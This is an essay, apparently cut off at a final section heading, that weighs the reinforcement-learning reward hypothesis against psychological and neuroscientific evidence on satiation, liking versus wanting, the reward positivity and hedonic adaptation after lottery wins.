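# Whether Satisfaction Can Be Captured by a Single Reward Number

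## Satisfaction, reward and what a single number could mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program receives the reward as a single number at each step, and its success is the total of those numbers. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals and people learn, which raises the question of whether one number could also represent human satisfaction. Satisfaction comes from food, company, rest, achievement and much else, and it fades and returns in ways that a running total may not capture.

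Suppose a person enjoys a bowl of soup, refuses a second bowl of the same soup, and then accepts some fruit. Most people would find this reasonable, because the second bowl was worth less to her after she had eaten the first. If every bowl had a fixed value of 6, her refusal would look like a mistake. It is also unclear how to measure the soup's value. The number could come from her enjoyment as she ate, her eagerness for more, her choice, or her opinion of the lunch later that evening, and these measures do not always agree.

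### Satisfaction, utility, liking and wanting

Satisfaction is how far a person judges or feels that they have what they want and need. The feeling is momentary, while the judgement can cover a whole life. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises national statistics offices on such surveys, separates the two in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). "Life evaluation" is a person's considered assessment of their life or some part of it, and "affect" is their feelings, usually at a particular time. A further component, eudaimonia, covers the sense that what one does is worthwhile. Surveys measure life evaluation by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, as close to 90% of OECD countries did by 2023. Questions about affect are most accurate when they cover a short period, such as the past day. The OECD does not assume that the things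 it lists under each component add up to a total.

Economists mostly use a different word, utility, and *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of it. Experienced utility is pleasure and the absence of pain, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. Decision utility, the meaning used in modern economics, is the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which an economist infers from choices or from what the person would pay. A utility function in this modern sense assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected number is higher. The definition does not refer to pleasure. The paper gives the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the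 toasters. They therefore have the same decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

People with ordinary memories show a milder version. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and on another trial did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some extra. The proposed explanation is that people remember an episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its end, then choose based on that memory. One episode can therefore yield three different measures: the record of feeling as it happened, the later rating, and the choice. To get the first, people in these studies moved a sliding knob as they watched a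 film, or reported their discomfort every minute during a medical procedure. In daily life, some researchers instead prompt people with a beeper. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) considers the day reconstruction method, in which people go back over the previous day episode by episode.

Neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure of having a reward, from wanting, the motivation to get it. Researchers measure liking by people's ratings or, in infants and animals, by facial reactions. Rats, for example, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Researchers measure wanting by effort, such as how often an animal or person will press a button. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that each can occur without the other. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the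 dopamine (a chemical messenger) in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate or pursued any reward, yet reacted normally to sugar solution placed in their mouths. Cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too small for them to feel, even though they reported that the button was worthless.

Lesions and addictive drugs are unusual cases, and the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls takes a different view of ordinary reward. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that the same specification of a reward accounts both for working to get it and for the emotion on getting it, which would be an economical arrangement for evolution to have reached. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) cites contrary evidence from thirsty but otherwise ordinary adults who saw happy faces flashed too briefly to notice. They poured and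 drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, though their reported mood did not change. This is good evidence that motivation can change without a change in mood, but weaker evidence about liking, since mood is not the same as the pleasure of the drink. It is reasonable to suppose that the soup eater's liking and wanting fell together, as long as nobody treats a measurement of one as a measurement of the other.

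### How reinforcement learning uses reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state.

A robot that collects empty cans makes a simple example. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low, and its actions are to search, to wait for someone to bring a can, or to go and recharge. Each can earns +1. If the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. Recharging earns nothing, and a robot that looked only at the next reward would never do it. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later ones counting for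 less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives as R₃ contributes 8.1, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Recharging has an immediate reward of zero but can still lead to a state of high value, because value includes the rewards expected later.

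Designers have some freedom in choosing what the state includes, and this matters a great deal for the soup example. The state should include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment. This includes a person's muscles and sense organs and, by the same reasoning, her stomach. Fullness can then be part of the state, just as battery charge is for the robot.

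Animals respond to such inner states, sometimes without any new learning. Berridge describes rats that learned to shrink from a lever because its appearance predicted a mouthful of disgustingly salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, even though they hadn't tasted the salt again and only their bodily state had changed.

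A scalar reward is one number at each step. A vector reward is several numbers at each step, one for each kind of reward or objective. For example, a mouthful of soup might bring 4 for taste and 2 for warmth. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. If the reward for soup drops after the first helping, it depends on earlier history when the agent observes only the bowl, but it can be Markov when the agent also observes its own fullness.

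### The reward hypothesis

The belief that scalar reward is enough is called the reward hypothesis. Its standard wording holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." maximising the expected total of "a received scalar signal". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Most of the words need interpreting, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) interprets them phrase by phrase.

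They take "goals and purposes" to be preferences about which of any two histories of observations and actions, or any two lotteries over such histories, is at least as good as the other. "Expected" means the average over chance, so an even chance of 10 or nothing counts the same as a certain 5. The total is the return, with a discount that may vary from step to step. "Received" can mean that the agent works out the reward from what it observes, or that someone outside, such as a designer, supplies it. "Well thought of" means only that ranking policies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by the goal. On this reading, the hypothesis could be true of a person whose brain contains no such number, as long as she behaves as if it did.

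Researchers rely on the reward hypothesis more than the arguments for it justify. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes it as central to current theory and practice, but notes that much biological learning seems easier to explain by internal drives than by external reward. On a teaching slide in *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". The mathematical question is closer to settled. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts this result as settling the hypothesis on its own terms.

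### Three claims that the soup separates

When people say that satisfaction is, or is not, a single number, they may have any of three claims in mind.

- **One ranking.** All outcomes can be placed on one scale, so that of any two either one is better or they are equally good.
- **One signal.** The learner receives a single number at each step, and learns from that.
- **Fixed worth.** Each event has a worth of its own, the same whenever it happens, and the worth of a day or a life is the sum.

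None of these implies the others. A person might receive separate signals for hunger, thirst and loneliness and still rank all her options on one scale when choosing. A robot might learn from one signal even though its designer has no settled view of how to weigh speed against safety; the signal then imposes a ranking that the designer never held. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise a similar concern in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Writing down a reward requires comparing everything in the same "currency", even a walk on the beach with eating breakfast, and they doubt that this is always appropriate.

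Suppose the soup eater's possible lunches score 6 for one bowl of soup, 5 for two bowls, and 8 for soup followed by fruit. A bowl of soup can't have a fixed worth, because if one bowl is worth 6, two should score 12. The three lunches can still be ranked on a single scale. A single reward signal also works if the first bowl gives a reward of 6, the second −1, and fruit after soup 2, since these rewards add up to the scores. Bowling and colleagues give a general recipe, which is to set the reward for each new event to the utility of the history with that event added, minus the utility of the history without it. This works whenever preferences meet the four classical conditions for having a utility function. It requires memory, because the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For soup, keeping track of fullness and the last flavour would probably be enough.

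That shows the refusal is compatible with one ranking and one signal, but not that she has either. She would have behaved the same way with two separate signals, one for savoury food and one for sweet, each fading as she ate. She might even have no common scale for soup and fruit, and just follow a habit of eating one helping of each. Her behaviour would look the same in all three cases, so even strong evidence that repetition dulls a reward cannot by itself establish whether there is one signal or several.

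Another option is to keep adding but drop the assumption that each outcome has a fixed worth. Kahneman and colleagues grant that adding up the worth of outcomes "is not reasonable", because whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or at a computer. They add up moments of feeling instead. If the feeling at each moment already reflects everything that came before, the second bowl enters the sum as less pleasant minutes. They prove that total utility is a sum over time of suitably rescaled momentary feeling, given three assumptions: a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged, raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one stretch of an episode with a better one always improves the whole, whatever surrounds it. Order therefore doesn't affect the total, so a lunch that starts badly and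 ends well scores the same as one with the same feelings in reverse. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both with this indifference to timing and with the assumption that stretches can be judged separately. Those objections are serious, but they concern how to judge a life from its moments, and a refused bowl of soup is not evidence for or against them.

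### Diminishing marginal utility and its neighbours

Economists have long called the second bowl's lower worth diminishing marginal utility. Each further unit of a good adds less utility than the unit before, as a tenth coat adds less than a second. This is a relation between amounts, and it holds even if no time passes.

Psychologists use other terms for processes that take time. Satiation is the temporary fall in a reward's value as a person consumes more of it. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, which need not be a reward and can be as simple as a clock's ticking. Hedonic adaptation occurs when a lasting change, such as a new house, has less effect on a person's happiness or satisfaction as months or years pass. Kahneman and Sugden note that people underestimate this adaptation when they forecast their own feelings.

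The refused soup is a case of satiation. Kahneman and colleagues remark that the pleasure of food normally drops to zero or below when people keep eating past fullness, so a second bowl can be worse than none even when it is free. Diminishing marginal utility can account for the effect of the amount eaten at a single lunch. But the eater will probably want soup again tomorrow, and a curve that relates utility to the number of bowls can't show this unless it also includes the time since the last one.

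## Why a repeated reward loses value

*Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981) reports an experiment very close to the example of the refused second bowl of soup. Thirty-two students tasted eight foods, including chicken, roast beef, walnuts, raisins and white bread, and rated the taste of each from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student then got a large helping of just one of the eight for lunch, picked at random, and rated all eight again 2 minutes and 20 minutes after eating enough. On average, the rating of the food eaten had fallen by 0.97 points at 2 minutes and 0.83 at 20 minutes, while the ratings of the other foods had fallen by 0.27 and 0.26. Roast beef was the only exception, as the students who had filled up on it still found it pleasant.

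This is sensory-specific satiety, meaning satiation that affects the food just eaten more than other foods. In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether it changes what people eat. They gave 24 students a first course of either sausages or cheese on crackers, took ratings, and then served an unexpected second course. Students who got the same food again ate an average of 1,394 kilojoules of it, while those who got the other food ate 2,937. Students tended to eat less of a food the more their liking for it had dropped (a rank correlation of 0.68).

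Ratings of well-liked foods have more room to fall, and earlier work had found that foods people rate highly at the start of a meal do lose more. Higher starting ratings can't fully explain the result here, because the eaten food ended up with a lower rating than the uneaten one, 0.08 against 0.85. In both experiments the eaten food's final rating was close to zero, so on average people stopped eating when the food no longer tasted pleasant but had not yet become unpleasant.

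Liking also fell for foods similar to the one eaten. Eating sausages made chicken less appealing, while cookies, raisins and bananas tended to become slightly more appealing. General fullness alone can't explain this pattern, because it would lower liking for every food by a similar amount. An artificial agent whose rewards were meant to reproduce these ratings would therefore have to track how similar the next food was to the last, as well as its own fullness.

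If each food loses its appeal separately, people should eat more when a meal is varied. In *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding*, Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982) report that people ate a third more when four successive plates of sandwiches had different fillings than when all four had the same filling. People also ate more when offered three yoghurts that differed in flavour, texture and colour than when offered only their favourite. Offering raspberry, strawberry and cherry yoghurts with the same texture and colour did not increase intake, although people could easily tell them apart. Varying the flavour alone increased intake only when the flavours were very different. People ate 15% more when offered cream cheese sandwiches in three flavours (salt, curry powder and sweetened lemon) than when offered only their favourite flavour.

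### Bodily need and the senses

One explanation is that pleasure depends on what the body needs, as the physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in the 1970s. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* (Shanahan and Kahnt, 2022) describes his best-known test. People who had not eaten smelled orange syrup repeatedly over an hour and kept rating it as pleasant. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings fell steeply over an hour. Cabanac called this alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". The syrup smells the same throughout, but its pleasantness changes with the state of the body. His group later found that a meal made the smells of cheese and fish less pleasant but did not change how pleasant lavender and bleach smelled.

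Alliesthesia seems to start in the gut. Glucose delivered straight into the stomach through a tube made sugar less pleasant, but sugar solution that people swilled and spat out did not. According to Rolls and colleagues, the pleasantness of a sugar solution fell slowly, reaching its lowest point about 45 minutes after the glucose, and the taste of salt did not change.

The lunch experiments are hard to explain in this way because pleasantness had already dropped two minutes after the meal, when the body had had little time to absorb anything. The same researchers cite an earlier finding that cyclamate, a sweetener with no nutritional value, reduced the pleasantness of sugar solution nearly as much as glucose did. In their own tests, consuming either a low-energy orange drink or a low-energy meat-flavoured soup made that item less pleasant but had little effect on the pleasantness of the other.

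Bell, Roe and Rolls (2003) tested the effects of volume and energy separately in *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content*. On each of three days, 36 women drank a different version of a milk-based liquid: 300 ml with 2,067 kilojoules, 600 ml with the same energy, or 600 ml with twice the energy. Doubling the volume increased sensory-specific satiety, but doubling the energy as well did not increase it further. This is evidence against energy as the cause, but it does not prove that the senses are responsible, because a larger drink stretches the stomach more as well as spending longer in the mouth.

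Experiments in which no food reaches the stomach give more direct evidence. The primary study is Rolls and Rolls (1997), *Olfactory Sensory-Specific Satiety in Humans*, which used foods such as banana and chicken. After people chewed a food without swallowing it, or just smelled it for five minutes, they found its smell less pleasant, though the effect was smaller than after a meal.

Pasta and sweets provide another test, because experimenters can change how they look or feel without changing the nutrients. Rolls and colleagues served spaghetti, bow ties and hoops in successive courses with the same tomato sauce, and people ate about 14% more than when every course was their favourite shape. They also gave schoolchildren Smarties, sugar-coated chocolates that differ only in colour. After eating one colour, the children rated it as less pleasant relative to the others, which no theory based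 on nutrients alone predicts. However, a mixture of colours did not lead them to eat more.

The evidence fits a slow process that depends on what reaches the gut and a fast one that depends on what the person has just seen, smelled and tasted. The two normally work together, but they can conflict. For example, someone who is short of energy but has eaten only bread may find more bread unappealing even though it would benefit her.

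The fast process is commonly thought to be habituation, as when people stop noticing a clock's ticking. It is not simple numbness of the tongue or nose, since the students showed no sign of being unable to taste the food they had eaten, and another group had found that a meal changed how pleasant smells were without changing how strong they seemed. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, looked for something beyond habituation. They predicted that people would go off the eaten food more when the other foods were unavailable, but found no such difference.

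Barbara Rolls, one of the psychologists behind the 1981 experiments, nevertheless thinks that habituation is too simple an explanation. In an interview with Hetherington (2020), *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, she points to patients with eating disorders. Those with anorexia showed the largest drop in liking even though they ate little, and those with bulimia showed a small drop even though they ate about as much as healthy volunteers. She concludes that a lifetime of learning about foods plays a part. The comparison is suggestive, but patients with anorexia may also have their own reasons for saying they no longer like a food. The interview also reports that after a person has eaten one soup, other soups become less pleasant too.

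### How value comes back

Satiation wears off, but not always at the same rate. Hetherington, Rolls and Burley (1989), in *The time course of sensory specific satiety*, tracked people's ratings of food for an hour after they ate. The drop was greatest at 2 minutes for every sensory quality rated. Cheese on crackers, the best-liked food, regained some of the pleasantness of its taste and texture within the hour. Contrary to the 1981 result, people ate similar amounts in a second course whether it was the same food or a different one. Partial recovery may be the reason, though the researchers noted it only for the best-liked food. Whatever the reason, a lower pleasantness rating does not always mean that people will eat less.

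Appetite for a food can also fail to recover fully between meals. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (Rolls, 2021) cites research in an Ethiopian refugee camp that found a long-term form of sensory-specific satiety, and advises people who design food for long-term use to allow for it. So a reward model in which satiation resets overnight would describe the soup eater correctly if she had soup once, but might not if she had been eating it daily for months.

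Recalling variety can restore enjoyment, as time can. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in *Variety Amnesia*, found that people who had tired of something enjoyed it more if they first recalled the variety of similar things they had consumed since. Participants did not recall this variety unprompted. Recalling other songs, for example, changes neither how much time has passed nor how full someone is, so at least part of satiation depends on how repetitive the past seems at that moment.

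### Satiation with songs, television and sweets

Rolls suggests that the same kind of satiation probably applies to every type of reward but not to punishments. His evolutionary explanation is that an animal needs many different things to survive and reproduce and should not get stuck on one. Consumer psychologists have since tested goods that have little to do with hunger, and their results support his suggestion about rewards better than his suggestion about punishments.

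Nelson and Meyvis (2008), in *Interrupted Consumption*, had people listen to songs or sit in a massage chair, with or without a break. The break made both experiences more enjoyable. It also made unpleasant noises more irritating, which implies that people had been getting used to the noise as well. Given the choice, participants avoided breaks in pleasant experiences and took them in unpleasant ones, though the opposite would have served them better. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) found much the same for television in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*. Viewers preferred to watch without advertisements, yet enjoyed many programmes more with them. The benefit disappeared for programmes that viewers did not tire of, as expected if interruptions work by undoing satiation.

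For a similar reason, a repeated reward loses value faster when the repetitions are closer together. In *Slow Down!*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2013) let some people choose how quickly to eat a favourite snack or play a video game, and made others wait longer between turns. Those who set their own pace went faster and enjoyed themselves less. They had not realised how much a longer gap would slow their loss of interest.

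These mistakes matter when choosing the source of a reward number. Suppose a designer infers the value of a snack from how quickly people reach for the next piece, which measures decision utility, not pleasure. An agent trained on this number would serve snacks quickly and without breaks. People would accept them but enjoy them less than at a slower pace. The designer could correct this by using reports of enjoyment instead, but only if the agent's state included the time since the last snack.

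None of these experiments separates habituation from boredom very cleanly, because a break could reduce either. Redden (2008) came closer in *Reducing Satiation* by changing only the description of what people ate. He gave people 22 jelly beans one at a time, while a screen labelled each bean either generally, such as jelly bean number 7, or by flavour, such as cherry number 7. People who saw the flavour labels grew tired of the beans more slowly. Redden's explanation is that detailed labels draw attention to differences, so the experience seems less repetitive.

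The label should not affect a purely sensory or bodily process. But it could direct people's attention to the taste of cherry when they would otherwise have noticed only sweetness, so the experiment does not rule out habituation, though it does make it hard to say what counts as a repeat. If the value of the next bowl of soup also depends on whether she thinks of lunch as "soup again" or as leek after tomato, the amount she has eaten and the flavour of the last bowl are not enough to predict it. A reward function could in principle include how she thinks of lunch as part of the state, but a record of what she ate would not show it.

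### Repeats that keep their appeal

The second time is not always worse. In the experiments in *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019), people went through a museum exhibit or watched a film. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The repeats were more enjoyable than people predicted. Participants tended to assume that they had already taken in everything, but those who went back noticed things they had missed.

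O'Brien's result concerns the gap between prediction and experience, so it is compatible with some decline. But it undermines the use of people's forecasts as evidence of how fast a reward fades. In the experiments on breaks and pace, by contrast, people expected too little satiation. The different materials probably explain the difference. A snack taken every few seconds offers nothing new after the first few mouthfuls, while a museum exhibit may still offer a good deal. People seem to underestimate how quickly they will tire of the snack and overestimate how quickly they will tire of the exhibit.

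Liking can also grow with exposure. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some as many as 25 times, and found that they judged the more frequent ones more favourably. The items were unfamiliar, people saw them only briefly, and they were not obviously rewards to begin with. Many people also learn to like coffee and chilli peppers, which Rolls and colleagues give as examples of flavours that are unpleasant at first. Robins-Hobden, French and Yeomans (2023), in *Exposure effects and sensory-specific satiety*, note that repeated exposure to something new can either increase or reduce the pleasure people take in it.

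There is no contradiction between the two effects if they work over different periods. Someone may like coffee more each month and still want a third cup less than the first. Satiation lowers the value of more coffee for now, while familiarity changes how good the next first cup will be. The practical consequence is that a rule that subtracts a little value at every repetition would be wrong for coffee over a year, and possibly for a good film over a week. Any rule of this kind needs at least a short-term part that recovers and a long-term part that can move in either direction. (Hedonic adaptation is a further matter, because it concerns circumstances that persist instead of repeating.)

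### Neurons that stop responding to one food

Edmund Rolls says that he first came across sensory-specific satiety in a monkey, before the human experiments. He was recording from a neuron in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control eating. The neuron responded to food but stopped responding once the monkey had drunk its fill of a sweet solution. Rolls then offered the monkey a peanut from his pocket. The neuron responded strongly, and the monkey ate the peanut.

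Researchers later traced the effect to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Rolls, Sienkiewicz and Yaxley (1989), in *Hunger Modulates the Responses to Gustatory Stimuli of Single Neurons*, measured how strongly single neurons there responded to different tastes while macaques drank glucose solution until they wanted no more. In one example, the monkey received 50 ml at a time, and the experimenters scored its behaviour after each portion, from strong acceptance to strong rejection. The neurons' response to glucose fell to zero as the monkeys went from drinking eagerly to refusing. In seven such experiments, the response to blackcurrant juice did not fall. In two others, the monkeys filled up on fruit juice, and the neurons stopped responding to juice but still responded to glucose. Critchley and Rolls (1996) found a less uniform effect for smell, with seven of nine orbitofrontal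 neurons responding less to the odour of a food after the monkey had eaten its fill of it.

Neurons at earlier stages of the taste system kept responding to glucose as before, which is a second reason to think that the monkeys could still taste it. Rolls proposes that the connections onto orbitofrontal neurons weaken with use over about the length of one course of a meal, and that signals from the gut make a further adjustment. Because different neurons respond to different combinations of taste and texture, this would let one food lose value while another kept it. He also sees an advantage in keeping recognition separate from value, since an animal can then remember where food is even when it isn't hungry.

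In these experiments, the neural response and the monkey's willingness to drink fell together, as one would expect if both reflected a single quantity. But the monkeys could not report their pleasure. Also, a neuron that signals the present value of a taste need not drive learning, which many neuroscientists attribute to a different signal. Shanahan and Kahnt describe a brain-imaging study in which people smelled banana and vanilla before and after eating bananas. The orbitofrontal response to the banana smell declined along with people's ratings of its pleasantness, although only five people took part.

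In *Savoring Satiety*, Simon, Müller and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 23 people who had skipped breakfast. During the scan, participants received one-millilitre sips of glucose solution or water and rated their liking for each on a nine-point scale. Liking for glucose fell by roughly 0.12 points with each sip, while liking for water rose by about 0.07. In the second half, participants could sometimes choose between the two, and all of them chose water every time. They had swallowed perhaps 3 grams of glucose by the end, compared with 100 grams in Cabanac's test, so fullness can hardly explain the drop in liking.

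Towards the end, the orbitofrontal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex (a region behind the forehead, near the midline) were more active when people were about to receive water than they had been at the start. The medial prefrontal cortex was also more active when people tasted the water. Simon and colleagues suggest that this region follows the rising value of the alternative. However, people had chosen the late sips of water but not the early ones, so the extra activity might come from choosing. The behavioural result is also less clear than it looks, because a sweeter glucose solution appeared only in the second half and was included in the same average, and thirst may have made water more attractive.

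The researchers searched the whole brain for activity that varied with how much each person's liking had changed, and found none that passed their statistical threshold. This is the most relevant result for whether pleasure and the brain's measure of it are one quantity, but it is weak evidence, because the study had only 23 participants and the researchers call it exploratory. The imaging evidence therefore connects brain activity to satiation in the group as a whole, but doesn't show that the people whose liking changed most also had the largest changes in brain activity.

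### The reward positivity after a full meal

The clearest evidence separating pleasure from a supposed learning signal comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. About a quarter to a third of a second after people learn they have won something, the EEG shows a larger positive voltage than when they learn they have won nothing. Researchers call this difference the reward positivity. According to an influential theory, it reflects a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives or now expects and the reward they expected before. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from this error.

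Shaffer, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation*, tested whether the reward positivity falls when a reward loses value. They recruited hungry volunteers and chose for each a sweet and a savoury snack that the person liked about equally. The volunteers then played a guessing game with three doors. After each guess, a blue or magenta arrow showed which snack they had won, or a zero showed that they had won nothing. A picture of the snack or an empty plate followed. Whichever door they picked, they won nothing in half the rounds and each snack in a quarter. Next, they ate as much as they could of one of the snacks. Before they played again, this time without the pictures, the experimenters told them that their winnings would determine what they ate afterwards.

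The meal worked as intended. On ten-point scales, average ratings changed as follows.

| Rating | Snack eaten: before → after | Other snack: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 8.46 → 5.65 | 8.31 → 7.43 |
| Desirability | 8.12 → 2.81 | 8.00 → 5.75 |

Desirability fell further than pleasantness for both snacks, and the desirability of the uneaten snack dropped clearly even though its pleasantness did not change significantly. Fullness seems to reduce how much people want food in general more than how pleasant they say it is. Similarly, Plailly and colleagues found that, with food smells, a meal changed appetite ratings more than pleasantness ratings. So the soup eater's liking and wanting probably both fell, but there is no reason to expect that they fell by the same amount. However, Simon and colleagues cite behavioural studies in which sensory-specific satiety affected liking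 and wanting equally.

The reward positivity did not change significantly for either snack. This is surprising if it measures a prediction error based on current pleasure. Let E be the value a player expects before opening a door, and v the value of a snack. Winning the snack gives an error of v − E, and winning nothing gives 0 − E. The reward positivity is the difference between the responses to these two outcomes, so if each response is proportional to the error, E cancels and the difference depends only on v. It should therefore have shrunk after the meal, and by more for the snack that the person had eaten. Ratings do not convert directly into voltages, but they fell substantially, by 2.81 points for pleasantness and 5.31 for desirability.

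The players also still remembered which arrow stood for which snack. After winning the snack they had not eaten, they switched doors on the next round 66% of the time, down from 73% before the meal. After winning the snack they were tired of, their switching rate barely changed, from 68% to 69%. The doors did not affect the prizes, so these choices were superstitious, but they still depended on which snack the players wanted.

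One explanation is that the reward positivity registers only that a person has won some food, not which food. Players could not predict which snack a door would bring, so when they chose, they could anticipate only food or nothing. Another possibility is that the arrows kept the value they had acquired while everyone was hungry. A learner that stores a value for each cue and updates it only from experience would keep the arrow's old value until it encountered the unwanted snack again, which the players never did because the pictures were gone. The rats, by contrast, jumped on the salt lever as soon as their bodies lacked salt, without having to relearn its value.

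Failing to detect a change is weaker evidence than showing that nothing changed. The EEG analysis included 31 people, and Shaffer and colleagues had not calculated in advance how many they would need. In the time window where the reward positivity was clearest, the change in the gap between the two snacks was not far from significance at two of the three electrode sites (p about 0.09). They also cite an experiment with contrary results, in which hungry people showed a larger reward positivity for food than for money, whereas people who had eaten responded about equally to both. Participants in that experiment received the outcomes directly instead of having to infer them from a cue. Shaffer and colleagues propose repeating their study with the snack pictures left in for the second round. If the reward positivity then fell for the eaten snack, the most likely explanation would be a stored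 value that needed updating. If it still did not fall, it would be hard to argue that this signal measures how much a person currently enjoys the reward.

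## How satisfaction adapts to circumstances and expectations

Satiation wears off, but the satisfaction from a lasting change such as a pay rise may fade permanently. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued in 1971 that it normally does, because people judge what they have against what they are used to, and that level rises when their circumstances improve. Someone whose income doubles is delighted at first, then comes to think of the new income as normal and wants more. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill, because a person on a treadmill keeps walking but stays in the same place.

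If people adapted completely to new circumstances, no lasting change in circumstances would have a lasting effect on their happiness. A number meant to track happiness would then have to depend on changes in a person's income, health and companionship rather than their levels. Researchers have found it hard to establish whether adaptation is this complete, and the most famous study of the question is one of the weakest.

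### Lottery winners and accident victims

In *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. They expected two processes to limit the winners' happiness: ordinary pleasures would seem dull next to the thrill of winning (contrast), and the winners would get used to the new pleasures that money could buy (habituation). The winners were no happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. The accident victims rated their present happiness lower than the controls did, although popular accounts often say they were about as happy as anyone else.

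With so few winners, the study could have missed a large effect. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, converted its result to standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. They found a gain in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, so the winners were on average about 0.17 standard deviations happier than the controls. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.7, a range that includes both no effect and a very large one.

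The study's design also has problems. Brickman and colleagues found their controls in phone books, not among other lottery players, and nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won. A single interview cannot show whether their happiness rose and then fell back.

### Swedish lottery players years later

Lindqvist and colleagues did a much better study, surveying 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and birth year who had held the same number of tickets that month. In two others, they compared people who had won prizes of different sizes under the same rules. Within each group, only chance determined how much each person won. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, and the researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any answers.

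Survey respondents rated how satisfied they were with their lives and, separately, how happy they were, both from 0 to 10. They also answered a question about their finances and a mental health questionnaire about recent feelings. The table shows the estimated effect, in standard deviations, of each $100,000 won.

| Measure | Effect of $100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
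| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The effect on life satisfaction is real but small, about 0.07 points on the 11-point scale. The effects on happiness and mental health could be zero, and both are significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. The gap between happiness and life satisfaction is surprising because people's answers to the two questions were strongly correlated (0.86). To judge the size of the effects, the researchers converted each prize into a yearly income over 20 years, so $100,000 became about $6,000 a year. The effect on life satisfaction was about what a comparison of richer and poorer Swedes would predict, but the effect on happiness was only about a third of the predicted size.

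The gain in life satisfaction did not fade. Among people surveyed at least 11 years after the draw, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, if anything larger than in the whole sample. Only satisfaction with finances seemed to decline with time. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is enough to rule out complete adaptation. Partial adaptation is still possible because the survey included nobody in the first five years after the draw. Winners could have been overjoyed for a year and then settled slightly above where they started.

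The effect may have lasted partly because the winners stayed richer. In earlier work, the same researchers found that Swedish winners spent their prizes slowly, worked a little less, and were still measurably richer more than a decade later. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from people's satisfaction with their finances. When the researchers held that constant, the effect shrank by 73%.

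### Marriage, bereavement, unemployment and disability

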